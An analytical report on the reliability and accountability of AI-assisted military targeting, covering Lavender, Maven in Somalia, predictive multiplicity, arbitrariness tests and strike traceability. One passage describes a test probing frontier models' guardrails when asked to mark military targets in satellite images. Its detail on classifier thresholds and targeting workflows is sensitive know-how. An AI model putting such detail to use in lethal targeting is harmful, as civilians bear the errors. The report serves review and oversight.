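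Both figures are shares of incidents in which civilians came to harm, not error rates for strikes, so a bomb on a wrongly identified but empty house would appear in neither. An earlier study by Khan and a sociologist also measured civilian deaths, but it had a better denominator because it started from strikes rather than from complaints. They investigated 103 airstrikes in one sample area of northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian. Khan told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that this rate was 31 times what the Pentagon claimed.

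Khan's account of how the military assessed the reports explains much of the difference. Investigators visited the site in only one of the 1,311 assessments and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. They relied mostly on video, which was often too short. On 6 January 2017, a planned strike on an ISIS "foreign fighter headquarters" in Mosul killed 16 people in three civilian homes, while the houses ISIS used, down the street, were untouched. The footage from after the strike lasted 1 minute and 22 seconds and showed no dead civilians, so the military rejected the report. It acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of enquiries from the newspaper.

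The military missed other cases because its strike logs were poor. Of the reports it rejected, it rejected more than half because it could match them to no recorded strike, or to too many. Khan found numerous strike logs that were incomplete or inaccurate, and the coalition often knew this. In many cases, the unit that carried out the strike also assessed it. The assessment forms had no specific boxes for the causes of a fatal error, so even an honest reviewer could not easily have counted misidentifications. An armed force that wants to estimate its software's error rate has to include misidentification on these forms.

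### The sample check of Lavender

The Israeli army reportedly sampled the identifications made by its Lavender software before relying on them in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli news site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software rates almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely that person is to be a militant, by comparing their phone contacts, movements and other data with those of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, they said, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

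About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved its use on a large scale. From then on, one senior officer said, the check before a strike on a suspected junior militant took about 20 seconds and established only that the target was a man. This check can remove women from the list, but it cannot detect men whom the software has marked by mistake.

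The reported sample was random and statistically reasonable enough. If it contained 300 people, the margin of error was about 3 percentage points either way. The staff drew it from people Lavender had already selected, so the 90 per cent figure measures precision and gives no information about militants the system missed. If the same precision held across 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would be wrongly named. The officers' superiors could have described that result as 3,700 wrong names or as a false positive rate below 0.2 per cent in a population of 2.3 million.

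But there are reasons to doubt that 10 per cent of the people on the list were wrongly marked. The senior officer said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days with too few targets, so precision was probably worse on those days than in the sample. The definition of a Hamas operative also widened at times, and the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

The ground truth was also vague. One officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, counts as an operative. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers labelled as operatives. Checkers who used an equally loose definition would have counted those workers as correct identifications. The army needed to establish membership of Hamas's military wing, which is a narrower category than "affiliation with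 Hamas".

The senior officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given a phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Checkers who confirmed from a file that the phone belonged to a militant could therefore approve an identification that led the air force to someone else's home. Checking who was in the house in each sampled case would have given a figure closer to the error rate of the strikes.

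The army rejects this account. The IDF, Israel's armed forces, told the Guardian that the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, adding that people make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

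RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims unless the army opens its systems. The 90 per cent figure is especially hard to test because it comes from unnamed sources and has no published sample size, definition or list of cases.

### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

When an armed force publishes no error rate, outsiders can try to infer one from harm to civilians. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, tried this for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) relies on reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven's image-recognition software reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared the two years before that date with the two years after.

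Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that strikes Airwars attributed to US forces rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Much of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from roughly one in seven (about 9 strikes) to more than one in five (over 30 strikes). If the underlying risk had stayed the same and each strike were independent, a difference in shares of that size would appear by chance about one time in four.

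The design cannot separate Maven's effects from those of other causes, because the rules for strikes changed in the same year. Brian Castner told Democracy Now! that a March 2017 directive replaced a standard requiring near certainty before a strike. Oladipo (2026) reports in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that the Pentagon also let lower levels of command authorise strikes. Either change could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without new software. The "before" period also includes nine months under the looser rules, so it doesn't reflect only the old ones.

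Shabibi acknowledges other causes and the secrecy about which strikes used AI. The study's main claim is more modest, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support this claim, although they could not have revealed a small benefit that the looser rules outweighed. To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need a record of whether the software contributed to each strike. They could then compare strikes with and without it in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets.

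Even that comparison would measure harm instead of wrong identifications. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 US raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected that claim. If the software's output was "vehicle", a precision test would count the detection as correct regardless of who was inside.

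The data for such studies is also becoming scarcer. The Intercept (2020) described how Airwars built its Somalia data from Africa Command's statements, news reports, photographs, social media and military documents that journalists had obtained. Airwars and the command already disagreed widely on the totals. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, citing the Guardian, reports that the command accepts 6 civilian deaths over the years of its operations, while Airwars counts up to 170 in 103 suspected incidents. The command no longer publishes casualty assessments and sometimes withholds the area of a strike, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). Without a location, a reviewer may be unable to match a strike to a village's account of it. Many of the reports in Khan's archive failed because reviewers could not make that match.

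### Published accuracy figures for Maven

The published figures for Maven's accuracy are old. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Military Times repeats, show that Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Manson's book, which Bot Mutiny cites, reports that the first generation of models had detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 per cent. Image-recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so these figures should not be used to describe the system that US forces used in Iran in 2026.

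The accuracy figures were also hard to interpret when they were new, because "accuracy" could mean any of the measures above. A figure of 60 per cent could mean that the software missed four objects in ten, if it was recall, or that four in ten of the objects it marked were something else, if it was precision. Low precision matters much less when analysts check every mark before anyone acts on it than it does in an autonomous weapon.

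Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026) gave more recent error rates for leading general-purpose AI models that searched drone and satellite images for people and targets. One test used public satellite photographs of the Minab school from 2024 and 2025, when a wall already separated it from the naval base. The testers asked each model to mark military targets and counted an error when a box covered the school or a point fell inside its outline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. It marked the school in 69 per cent of trials when told the images were real, and in 72 per cent when told they came from a video game. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said that today's leading models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

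The test did not involve Maven or establish that any of the models had a part in the strike. Every trial concerned the same building, so the 69 per cent figure measures how often the model repeats one mistake. It is not a false positive rate in the sense used for the invented season. To estimate how often the model would mark schools in general, the testers would need photographs of many randomly chosen schools, some beside military bases and most not.

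## When a target identification is arbitrary

A target identification is arbitrary if it rests on no reason relevant to whether anyone may attack the object, or if irrelevant details would change the identification. An error rate measures how often the munition is wrong, but the family of the lorry's driver might complain instead that it picked out this lorry for no good reason. Lawyers, philosophers and statisticians use "arbitrary" differently. A reviewer who calls a strike arbitrary should say which meaning applies, because each requires different evidence.

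### Arbitrary killing in law

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids states from arbitrarily depriving anyone of life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets this article in *General comment No. 36*. In its view, a killing that breaks international or domestic law is generally arbitrary, but one that domestic law permits can be arbitrary too. The committee also considers injustice, lack of predictability and lack of due process, and whether the force was reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

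The UN Human Rights Committee regards lethal force in war as generally not arbitrary if it complies with international humanitarian law. Indiscriminate attacks and failures to take precautions violate Article 6. According to records of the committee's drafting debate, its rapporteur, Yuval Shany, explained that a practice could comply with humanitarian law without necessarily complying with human rights law.

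For the pipe lorry, the legal question is mostly whether the planners did what the law of war required. If they took every feasible precaution and followed the other rules, the driver's death would generally not be arbitrary in law, however oddly the classifier behaved. The death probably would be arbitrary if they knew that the classifier confused pipes with launch tubes and sent the munition over farmland anyway. Article 6 protects people, and destroying an unoccupied lorry does not deprive anyone of life. However, the committee holds that a state can breach the article by creating a foreseeable threat to life even if nobody dies.

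The mention of predictability may matter for machine learning. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and argues that such weapons could be indiscriminate by nature. It bases this on the law of war, not human rights law. A reviewer who shows that an identification depended on details nobody could have foreseen has evidence for the ICRC's argument and for the argument that the identification was arbitrary under human rights law.

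The UN Human Rights Committee also says states should generally disclose how they identify military targets and must investigate suspected violations. But its general comments do not bind states, and the United States and Israel dispute that the treaty applies to what they do outside their territory.

### Killing without a relevant reason

In ethics, an attack is arbitrary if the reason for it has nothing to do with what makes the target legitimate. A rocket launcher is a legitimate target because of its rockets. Launch tubes are connected with the rockets, though imperfectly, but a camouflage net is not, so attacking a launcher because it has a net would be arbitrary.

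Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that every killing by a machine is arbitrary, because a machine cannot understand reasons or show mercy. The UN Human Rights Committee has a related concern about weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", and says that states should not develop or operate them unless it is established that their use conforms with Article 6. The argument is strongest for weapons that target people, because whether a soldier may attack someone can depend on what that person is doing or intends to do, which sensors detect poorly. It is much weaker for the Harpy, which follows a signal that is direct evidence of a hostile radar, because that evidence can be a good reason for a strike even if the machine does not understand it.

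There is also a philosophical argument that arbitrary decisions often wrong nobody. An employer who shortlists applicants by a silly rule may be foolish, but applicants have no general right to a sensible rule. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version that makes an exception where some other right requires good reasons, and suggests that patients have such rights. The exception seems even clearer in war, where civilians have a right to life and attackers have a duty to distinguish them from combatants.

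### Outputs that depend on the choice of model

A neural network's initial weights are usually random, so engineers who train the same network twice can get two models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) say that a problem has predictive multiplicity when competing models perform almost equally well but give conflicting answers in individual cases.

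"Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" measures in two ways how much models with similar accuracy disagree. Ambiguity is the share of cases in which at least one competing model gives a different answer from the model in use. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if the users switched to a single competitor. In COMPAS, an American dataset on reoffending, switching from the most accurate model to one only 1 per cent less accurate changed the predictions for over 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, the prediction depended on which model the users chose. These figures are worst cases, because the method searches for the good models that disagree most.

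Recent work finds that image models that differ only by chance disagree about many images. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying random elements such as the starting weights and the order of the training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of thing, including lorries, the networks averaged about 86 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation within each pool of half a percentage point or less. For up to about half the test images, at least two networks of nearly equal accuracy gave different labels. An image counted even if only one network in the pool of 100 labelled it differently from the rest, so the result does not mean that half the labels were arbitrary.

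Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 networks for each combination of medical dataset and network design, changing only the starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which any of the 50 disagreed ranged from 1.2 per cent for one design on blood cells to 50 per cent for another on breast ultrasound. The ultrasound networks had only 546 training images, against nearly 12,000 for blood cells. An armed force may have few pictures of an enemy's newest launcher, so its classifier could behave more like the ultrasound networks.

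Many models can be similarly accurate without disagreeing much about individual cases. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examined a risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. It found many similarly accurate models, but they disagreed about individual prisoners far less than the theoretical maximum. These models were simple scoring systems, so the result may not carry over to image networks. A reviewer has to measure the disagreement for the system and the case in question.

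Two models that rarely disagree overall can still disagree about many of the strikes. Marx and colleagues prove that two equally accurate models can disagree on at most twice the share of cases that each gets wrong. In the invented season, the munitions made 24 mistakes among 1,000 vehicles by wrongly attacking 19 and missing 5 launchers. An equally accurate model could therefore differ on at most 48 vehicles, or less than 5 per cent. Suppose it made the same numbers of wrong attacks and misses, but all on different vehicles. It would have spared the 19 vehicles wrongly attacked and missed 5 of the launchers that the munitions hit, so 24 of the 64 strikes would not have happened. Real models would probably share many of their mistakes, since a load of pipes resembles launch tubes whichever random numbers the engineers start from.

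### How error and arbitrariness differ

| | Relevant reason, stable result | Arbitrary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right** | Every retrained model attacks a launcher because of its raised tubes | The munition hits a real launcher because of the camouflage net over it |
| **Wrong** | Every retrained model, like every human observer, takes a well-made decoy for a launcher | The munition hits a pipe lorry that many equally accurate models would have spared |

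When a system mistakes a decoy for a launcher, the mistake has a good explanation, because the enemy built the decoy to have the features that mark a launcher. An error rate counts this mistake the same as mistaking a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher.

Lockfisch and colleagues sorted their medical images into those that all models classified correctly, those on which models disagreed, and those that all models got wrong. Some chest X-rays fell into the last group. Comparing models could not have exposed those mistakes, so a reviewer who finds perfect agreement still needs ground truth.

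### Retraining the classifier

Suppose engineers retrain the munition's classifier ten times, using the original training images but different starting weights. They confirm that the ten models are about equally accurate and run the logged images of the pipe lorry through each. Six models score the lorry at 0.80 or more, which would trigger an attack, and the other four score it lower.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this kind of split by self-consistency, the probability that two models drawn at random from the same training process give the same answer. Ten models make 45 pairs. Both models attack in 15 pairs and both hold fire in 6, so they agree in 21 of 45, or about 47 per cent. In general, if B₁ models attack and B₀ do not, out of B in total:

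self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Ten models would score 100 per cent if they all agreed and 44 per cent, the lowest possible score, if they split evenly, so the identification of the lorry was almost as unstable as it could be. The munition carried one model, and whether the driver lived depended in large part on the random numbers at the start of that model's training.

Cooper and colleagues found that arbitrary predictions are common in some datasets. When they trained 101 models on resampled versions of the COMPAS data, nearly a quarter of the people in the test set had a self-consistency of about 50 per cent.

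Ten models give only a rough estimate. If the engineers trained thousands, the share that attacked the lorry could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. If 60 of 100 models attacked it, the range would narrow to about 50 to 70 per cent.

The result also depends on the models being equally good, which is hard to establish. When Lockfisch and colleagues compared overall accuracy, they could statistically separate only two of their 1,000 main models from the best in their group. But the breast ultrasound test set had only 156 images, and accuracy within one group varied by up to 16 per cent. A stricter test, which compared models image by image, separated many more. For one network design on abdominal scans, only 12 per cent of the other models were indistinguishable from the best on the test images. If the four models that did not identify the lorry as a target proved more accurate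 than the other six, the reviewer should report that the force could have fielded a better classifier.

A target identification can also depend on chance in how the training images were labelled. Two people labelling a blurred vehicle may disagree about whether it is a launcher, and the classifier learns whichever label the engineers kept. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) describes a way to estimate how much a model's predictions could change with different training labels. A review that varies only the model's starting weights would miss this source of variation.

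### Small changes to the image

Reviewers can also alter the logged images in ways that don't change what the vehicle is, then check whether the munition would still attack. This test requires the software used on the mission, but no retraining. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that process both images and text, includes blur, noise, weather effects, and changes to geometry, colour and resolution. It generates the alterations from fixed random seeds so others can reproduce them exactly. Reviewers of a strike should do the same, or the armed force may be unable to check their result.

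Some alterations remove relevant evidence, such as covering part of the lorry's load or blurring the image so heavily that pipes and tubes can't be told apart. A sensible rule is to keep an altered image only if independent people who don't know the system's label still describe the vehicle as they did before.

If the mission log kept every score, it may already contain a natural version of this test, which the reviewer can do by counting frames. At ten frames per second, the camera took 150 images of the lorry during the supervisor's 15 seconds, and the load did not change. If the score reached 0.80 in 140 of those frames, the identification was fairly stable, but if it did so in only 30, the attack depended on which frames the software happened to use.

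The reviewer also needs to run the same alterations on known launchers with similar scores, to see whether the lorry's score was unusually unstable. Any vehicle that scores 0.83 is close to the threshold of 0.80, so a small change will often push it below.

Some models are very sensitive to such changes. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tested models on medical scans after shuffling the images in each scan. For one type of scan, the medical model MedGemma-27B changed its answer in an average of 52.6 per cent of cases, and the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-32B in 22.2 per cent. Each shuffled scan still showed the same patient with the same disease, though a radiologist might object that the order of the images carries some information.

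In the Vals AI test, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school in 69 per cent of trials. If the trials were independent, two chosen at random would agree on whether to mark it only about 57 per cent of the time. Part of that variation may come from using photographs from different years.

### Matched pairs

When reviewers suspect that a particular feature affects the decision, they can compare two cases that are alike in everything else. Suppose they want to know whether the munition's classifier responds to the colour of a lorry's cab. They take 40 logged images of pipe lorries and edit each to make two versions, one with a white cab and one with an army-green cab. The colour changes the decision for 12 of the lorries, and for 11 of those the software would attack only the green version.

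If colour had no consistent effect, the 12 lorries should divide roughly evenly. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 1, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6 times in 1,000. The reviewers should also repaint some cabs red, to check that the editing itself does not affect the software's output.

The experiment shows only that the lorry's green colour changed the decision. Somebody who knows the region has to judge whether that effect is arbitrary. Armies paint lorries green, so the colour is some evidence of military use, but if local farmers buy old army lorries, it mostly shows who owned the vehicle before.

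### Spurious features and bias

Reviewers can run a similar experiment on the camouflage net by digitally adding nets to images of farm machinery and removing them from images of launchers. If the launcher scores rise with the net and fall without it, the classifier relies on a spurious feature, one that appeared with launchers in the training data but does not make an object a launcher. Explanation methods, which highlight influential parts of an image, can suggest what to test. Using these methods, Apicella and colleagues concluded that models giving the same label may rely on different features, so a unanimous vote does not show that the models chose the label for the same reason or for a good one.

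Some features that a system uses to identify targets stand in for a group of people. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that any killing based on discrimination "in law or in fact" is arbitrary for that reason alone. The risk of discrimination is obvious when a system identifies people by clothing, age or sex, but a vehicle classifier can also discriminate indirectly. Suppose one ethnic community farms the irrigated valley in the search area and another herds animals in the hills. Nearly all the lorries that carry pipes belong to the farmers, so a classifier that mistakes pipes for launch tubes endangers the farmers more than the herders, although nobody gave it any data about ethnicity.

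To find such a pattern, reviewers would compare false positive rates for the two communities' vehicles, and then compare lorries with similar loads from each. If the difference disappears in the second comparison, the pipes explain it; if not, reviewers should look for another cause, such as poorer training images of the valley. Whether an unintended difference in risk counts as discrimination under Article 6 is a question for lawyers, but a force that learned of the difference and carried on would have a weaker defence.

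Predictions can also be less stable for one group than for another. Cooper and colleagues found that models trained on a dataset used to predict income contradicted each other more often about men than about women, but that in the COMPAS data the instability was almost the same across racial groups. George and colleagues report that chance in training labels often affects certain groups more. A reviewer should therefore calculate self-consistency for each group as well as overall.

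Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama submitted a working paper on bias in autonomous weapons to the Geneva expert group, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024).

### Does every threshold make some strikes arbitrary?

Wherever engineers set the threshold, some vehicle will score just above it, and a trivial change would push it below. If that makes a strike arbitrary, every rule with a cut-off is arbitrary, including speed limits and pass marks. This is a fair objection to counting only how many models would attack.

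The scores help show whether a split decision comes from the threshold or from the models. Suppose the ten retrained models scored the pipe lorry between 0.76 and 0.84. They would all rate it as very similar to a launcher, and their decisions would split only because people set the threshold at 0.80. If the scores ran from 0.20 to 0.95, the models would differ widely on how closely the lorry resembles a launcher, and moving the threshold would not change that. Models can also reach the same decision with very different scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two models that give the same yes-or-no answer in a case, although one puts the risk at 9.3 per cent and the other at 40 per cent.

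A force can also choose what happens in borderline cases. Cooper and colleagues propose that a group of models should give no answer when its self-consistency is too low, and use a minimum of 75 per cent in their experiments. With ten models, at least nine would have to agree, because a split of eight to two gives only 64 per cent. A munition with this rule would not have attacked the pipe lorry. On the income data, individual models were wrong 17 per cent of the time, while the group was wrong in 8 per cent of the cases it answered. The error rate in the cases it declined was close to 40 per cent, so most of the answers it withheld were of little value.

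Singh and Castillo recommend a stricter policy for prisons, which gives each prisoner the lowest risk level that any of the competing models assigns. A weapon following the same policy would attack only if every model identified the object as a target. Under either rule, the munition would have to run several models in flight and would fail to attack some launchers. Borderline cases would remain, but there is far better reason to attack a vehicle that nine in ten models label a launcher than one that six in ten do. The legal rule on doubt also favours holding fire when the object is normally civilian.

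### Human judgement varies too

Ten officers looking at the same lorry might also split six to four. Reviewers can check this by showing the images to ten officers, without the system's label, for the same 15 seconds. If the officers split as the models did, the images do not settle what the vehicle is, and the main fault was attacking on the basis of them. If all ten recognise pipes, reviewers cannot excuse the classifier on the grounds that officers would also have disagreed.

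Officers differ in their habits, so a pipe lorry that one crew would attack may be safe from the next. But an armed force that copies one classifier into every munition repeats the same mistake wherever pipe lorries appear, so the drivers in that valley are in danger all season while other civilians are not.

This consistency is an advantage, as supporters of automation can point out, because engineers can find a repeated fault and correct it everywhere at once. But applying a choice consistently does not provide a reason for making it. If a commander tossed a coin to decide whether pipe lorries were targets and then applied the result to every lorry, the drivers could still object that the commander had left the decision to chance.

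### A bad profile applied consistently

A target identification can pass every test of stability and still be arbitrary. Suppose planners define a militant as any man of fighting age in a certain town. The system learns this rule each of the ten times it is retrained, small changes to an image don't change its identifications, and it treats any two such men alike. But being a man of that age in that town is not a reason to attack anyone.

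Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that arbitrary targeting has happened without AI. It describes American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen, which relied on patterns of behaviour instead of confirmed identities and sometimes targeted men because of their age and where they lived. The article warns that software trained on those campaigns could repeat the practice, but it is an opinion piece and names no system trained this way. The reported training data for Lavender is a more specific concern. If it did label civil defence workers as operatives, ten models retrained on the same labels would probably all mark such workers, which illustrates Cooper and colleagues' point that a process can be perfectly self-consistent and wrong every time.

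Stability tests therefore have to be combined with an examination of the target profile. For each feature, someone should explain why it bears on whether an attack is allowed, then look for cases where the explanation fails. The ICRC doubts that general profiles suit objects that are military only because of their use, since the signs of such use depend on context. Evidence for a launcher can also depend on context. Tubes on a lorry are much stronger evidence in a desert where only the army drives than in a valley full of irrigation works.

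## Traceability of a strike to data, software and people

Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the data, software versions, settings and people that produced it. Before questioning the target profile behind the lorry strike, a reviewer has to find out which profile the munition carried that day and who approved it. Engineers need the original training images to retrain the classifier. Without traceability, reviewers may spend months testing a system that differs from the one used in the strike.

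### Related terms

Transparency means disclosing information to an audience, such as a parliament or the public. An armed force can hold a complete trace of the lorry strike without disclosing it. Explainability means somebody can give a meaningful reason for an output. A reviewer might establish that version 4.2 of the classifier scored the lorry 0.83 without knowing what about the pipes raised the score. Auditability means an independent person can obtain the records and check them, which is impossible if only the manufacturer's engineers have the software to read them.

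A system can also be easy to explain but hard to trace. The Patriot's rule about speed, altitude and angle of descent is easy to understand, but to trace the classification of the Tornado, an investigator would need a record of the exact values the battery was using that night.

Governments disagree about how much the word "traceable" covers. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks in Geneva on 2 September, the British delegate said that it means being able to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, and that it is generally not about tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Some technical writers use the word more narrowly, for matching an output to the inputs that produced it.

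The British usage fits engineering practice, but a review limited to it could establish how the lorry scored 0.83 without identifying who set the threshold at 0.80. The trace of a strike should therefore include people, even if engineers use another term for that part.

### The links in a full trace

The table follows the lorry strike back through each link. The details are invented, like the rest of the mission.

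| Link | What the records show | Who set it, approved it or could have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor data | 410 camera frames of the lorry over 41 seconds, with times, positions and camera settings | The operator who chose the camera mode |
| Scores | The lorry scored 0.83. An empty lorry of the same make scored 0.41, and the munition passed it by | The engineers who made the software act on the latest score instead of an average |
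| Target profile and threshold | "Wheeled rocket launcher", 0.80, lowered from 0.85 two days earlier | The targeting officer who lowered it, the commander who approved the change and the legal adviser who could have objected |
| Model version | Classifier 4.2, which replaced 4.1 nine days earlier | The manufacturer's engineers and the officer who accepted the update |
| Training data | 5,200 images of launchers and 61,000 of other vehicles, none of them carrying pipes | The manufacturer's data team and the project office that accepted the data |
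| Test results | A false positive rate of 2 per cent on a desert range, with no tests on farmland | The test unit and the board that approved the munition for "open terrain" |
| Mission limits | An area of 10 by 10 km, two hours, one attack | The planner who drew the area and the commander who approved it |
| Supervision | An alert 15 seconds before impact and no abort | The supervisor, and the officer who set the 15 seconds |

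The empty lorry's score suggests that the load was decisive. The lowered threshold mattered just as much. An auditor could not discover either fact from a log that held only the final score and the current settings.

Each person in the table may have acted reasonably with the information they had. The board approved the munition for open terrain, and an irrigated valley looks open on a map. If the planner never learned that all the tests took place in a desert, the fault lies in the communication between the board and the planner. A full trace therefore has to include the messages and briefings between people as well as their decisions.

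The link to training data is weaker than the others. Records can show which images the engineers used, but training adjusts millions of numbers in the network in response to all of them, so nobody can look up which images produced the 0.83. Engineers can still test a suspected cause. Six of the ten retrained models in the earlier experiment attacked the lorry. If the engineers add 300 photographs of pipe lorries to the training set, retrain ten more models and find that none of them attacks it, the earlier lack of such photographs is a good explanation for the mistake.

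The manufacturer may also refuse to hand over the training data. The December 2025 draft by the Geneva expert group (GGE on LAWS) encourages states to exchange practices on legal reviews but allows for "commercial restrictions on proprietary information". A force that buys its munitions from a foreign company will probably get access to that data after a strike only if the purchase contract grants it.

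A trace also leads only to things that contributed to the outcome. At Minab, it would lead to the old database entry but not to the analyst's 2019 remarks. Investigators have to search outside the trace to find information that people should have used but didn't.

### What a mission log should contain

The mission log is the part of the trace that the weapon and its operators create during the mission. It should record what the sensors measured, every detection with its score, which vehicle the tracker followed, the mode and rules in force, and each message or command with the times it was sent and received. It should also record faults, restarts and lost connections. All entries need times from the same clock, because a five-second difference between the munition's clock and the supervisor's would matter a great deal when the supervisor had 15 seconds to act.

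The log must identify files stored elsewhere, such as the classifier and the map. A hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents, is a more reliable identifier than a name like "4.2". Engineers sometimes correct a file without renaming it, but in practice any change to the file changes its hash. If the hash in the log matches that of the archived classifier, the reviewer has the classifier used in the strike.

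The munition can't transmit everything its camera sees. Suppose each frame takes up 2 megabytes. Ten frames a second would need a radio link of 160 megabits per second, and the munition's link carries 5. The designers have to choose what to send:

| Data sent during the flight | Megabits per second |
| --- | --- |
| Scores and positions of all tracked vehicles | 0.32 |
| A small cut-out image of the selected vehicle from every frame | 1.6 |
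| A cut-out of each of 20 other vehicles every two seconds | 1.6 |
| Total | 3.52 |

This selection fits, but the cut-outs omit the surroundings, including the irrigation ditches. The remaining capacity allows one complete frame about every 11 seconds. Designers who don't think about a later review may well leave those frames out, since the supervisor can work without them. When the munition transmits, an enemy can also locate it by its radio signal or jam the link. If the enemy jams the link, the log should show when the gap began and ended.

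Decision-support software needs a different log. For each proposed target, the log should record the source and date of every piece of intelligence, when somebody last checked it, and the other candidates on the list with their ranks. It should also record what the officer saw on the screen, since software often shows only part of the intelligence it used.

### Updates and learning in the field

An update can change which objects a weapon attacks even if the classifier stays the same. New camera software may sharpen the images, or a new compression method may blur them, and either can move the classifier's score for a lorry across the threshold. The version record should therefore cover everything between the lens and the decision. Munitions from the same batch may also carry different versions, so the force needs a record for each munition.

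Most machine-learning systems learn during development and stay fixed in use, but some could continue to learn in the field. A version number can't identify such a system, because its classifier may change between takeoff and attack.

If a munition's classifier learns in flight, engineers could save a copy of it at the moment of attack. But a network with 50 million adjustable numbers of four bytes each takes up 200 megabytes, which the munition's link would need more than five minutes to send. Engineers could also store the starting version and every image it learned from, then recompute the changes in order, but the link cannot carry all those images either. The simplest solution is to retrain the classifier only between missions, so that engineers can hash and test each new version.

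Legal reviews of weapons face a related problem, because lawyers approve a weapon before use and learning may then change it. Several legal scholars propose repeating the review throughout the weapon's service life, which requires deciding how big a change should trigger a new review. The December 2025 Geneva draft recommended a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Suppose ten updates each add 0.01 to a munition's score for pipe lorries, raising it from 0.73 to 0.83 in total. Together the updates make the munition attack the lorries, even though no single update looks significant.

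The same draft said that states should prevent a weapon from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning. It is unclear whether this provision would cover a classifier that changes what it recognises as a launcher. The search area and the threshold of 0.80 would stay as the planner set them, but different vehicles would meet that threshold.

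### The people at the end of the trace

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes a standard for tracing a system's effects to people. Its tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The paper also sets a tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons.

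The idea of tracing comes from older work on moral responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, nobody steers the munition in its last seconds, but someone may be responsible for the strike because of what they knew when they set the threshold or drew the search area.

The table names people for every link, but the lorry strike could still fail the tracing condition. The manufacturer's data team knew that the training images contained no pipe lorries but didn't know that the munition would fly over farmland, while the planner knew about the farms but not about the images. The planner could have understood the danger only if the test report was available and written in terms that a planner could follow. A reviewer can check this from distribution lists, briefing notes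 and training records.

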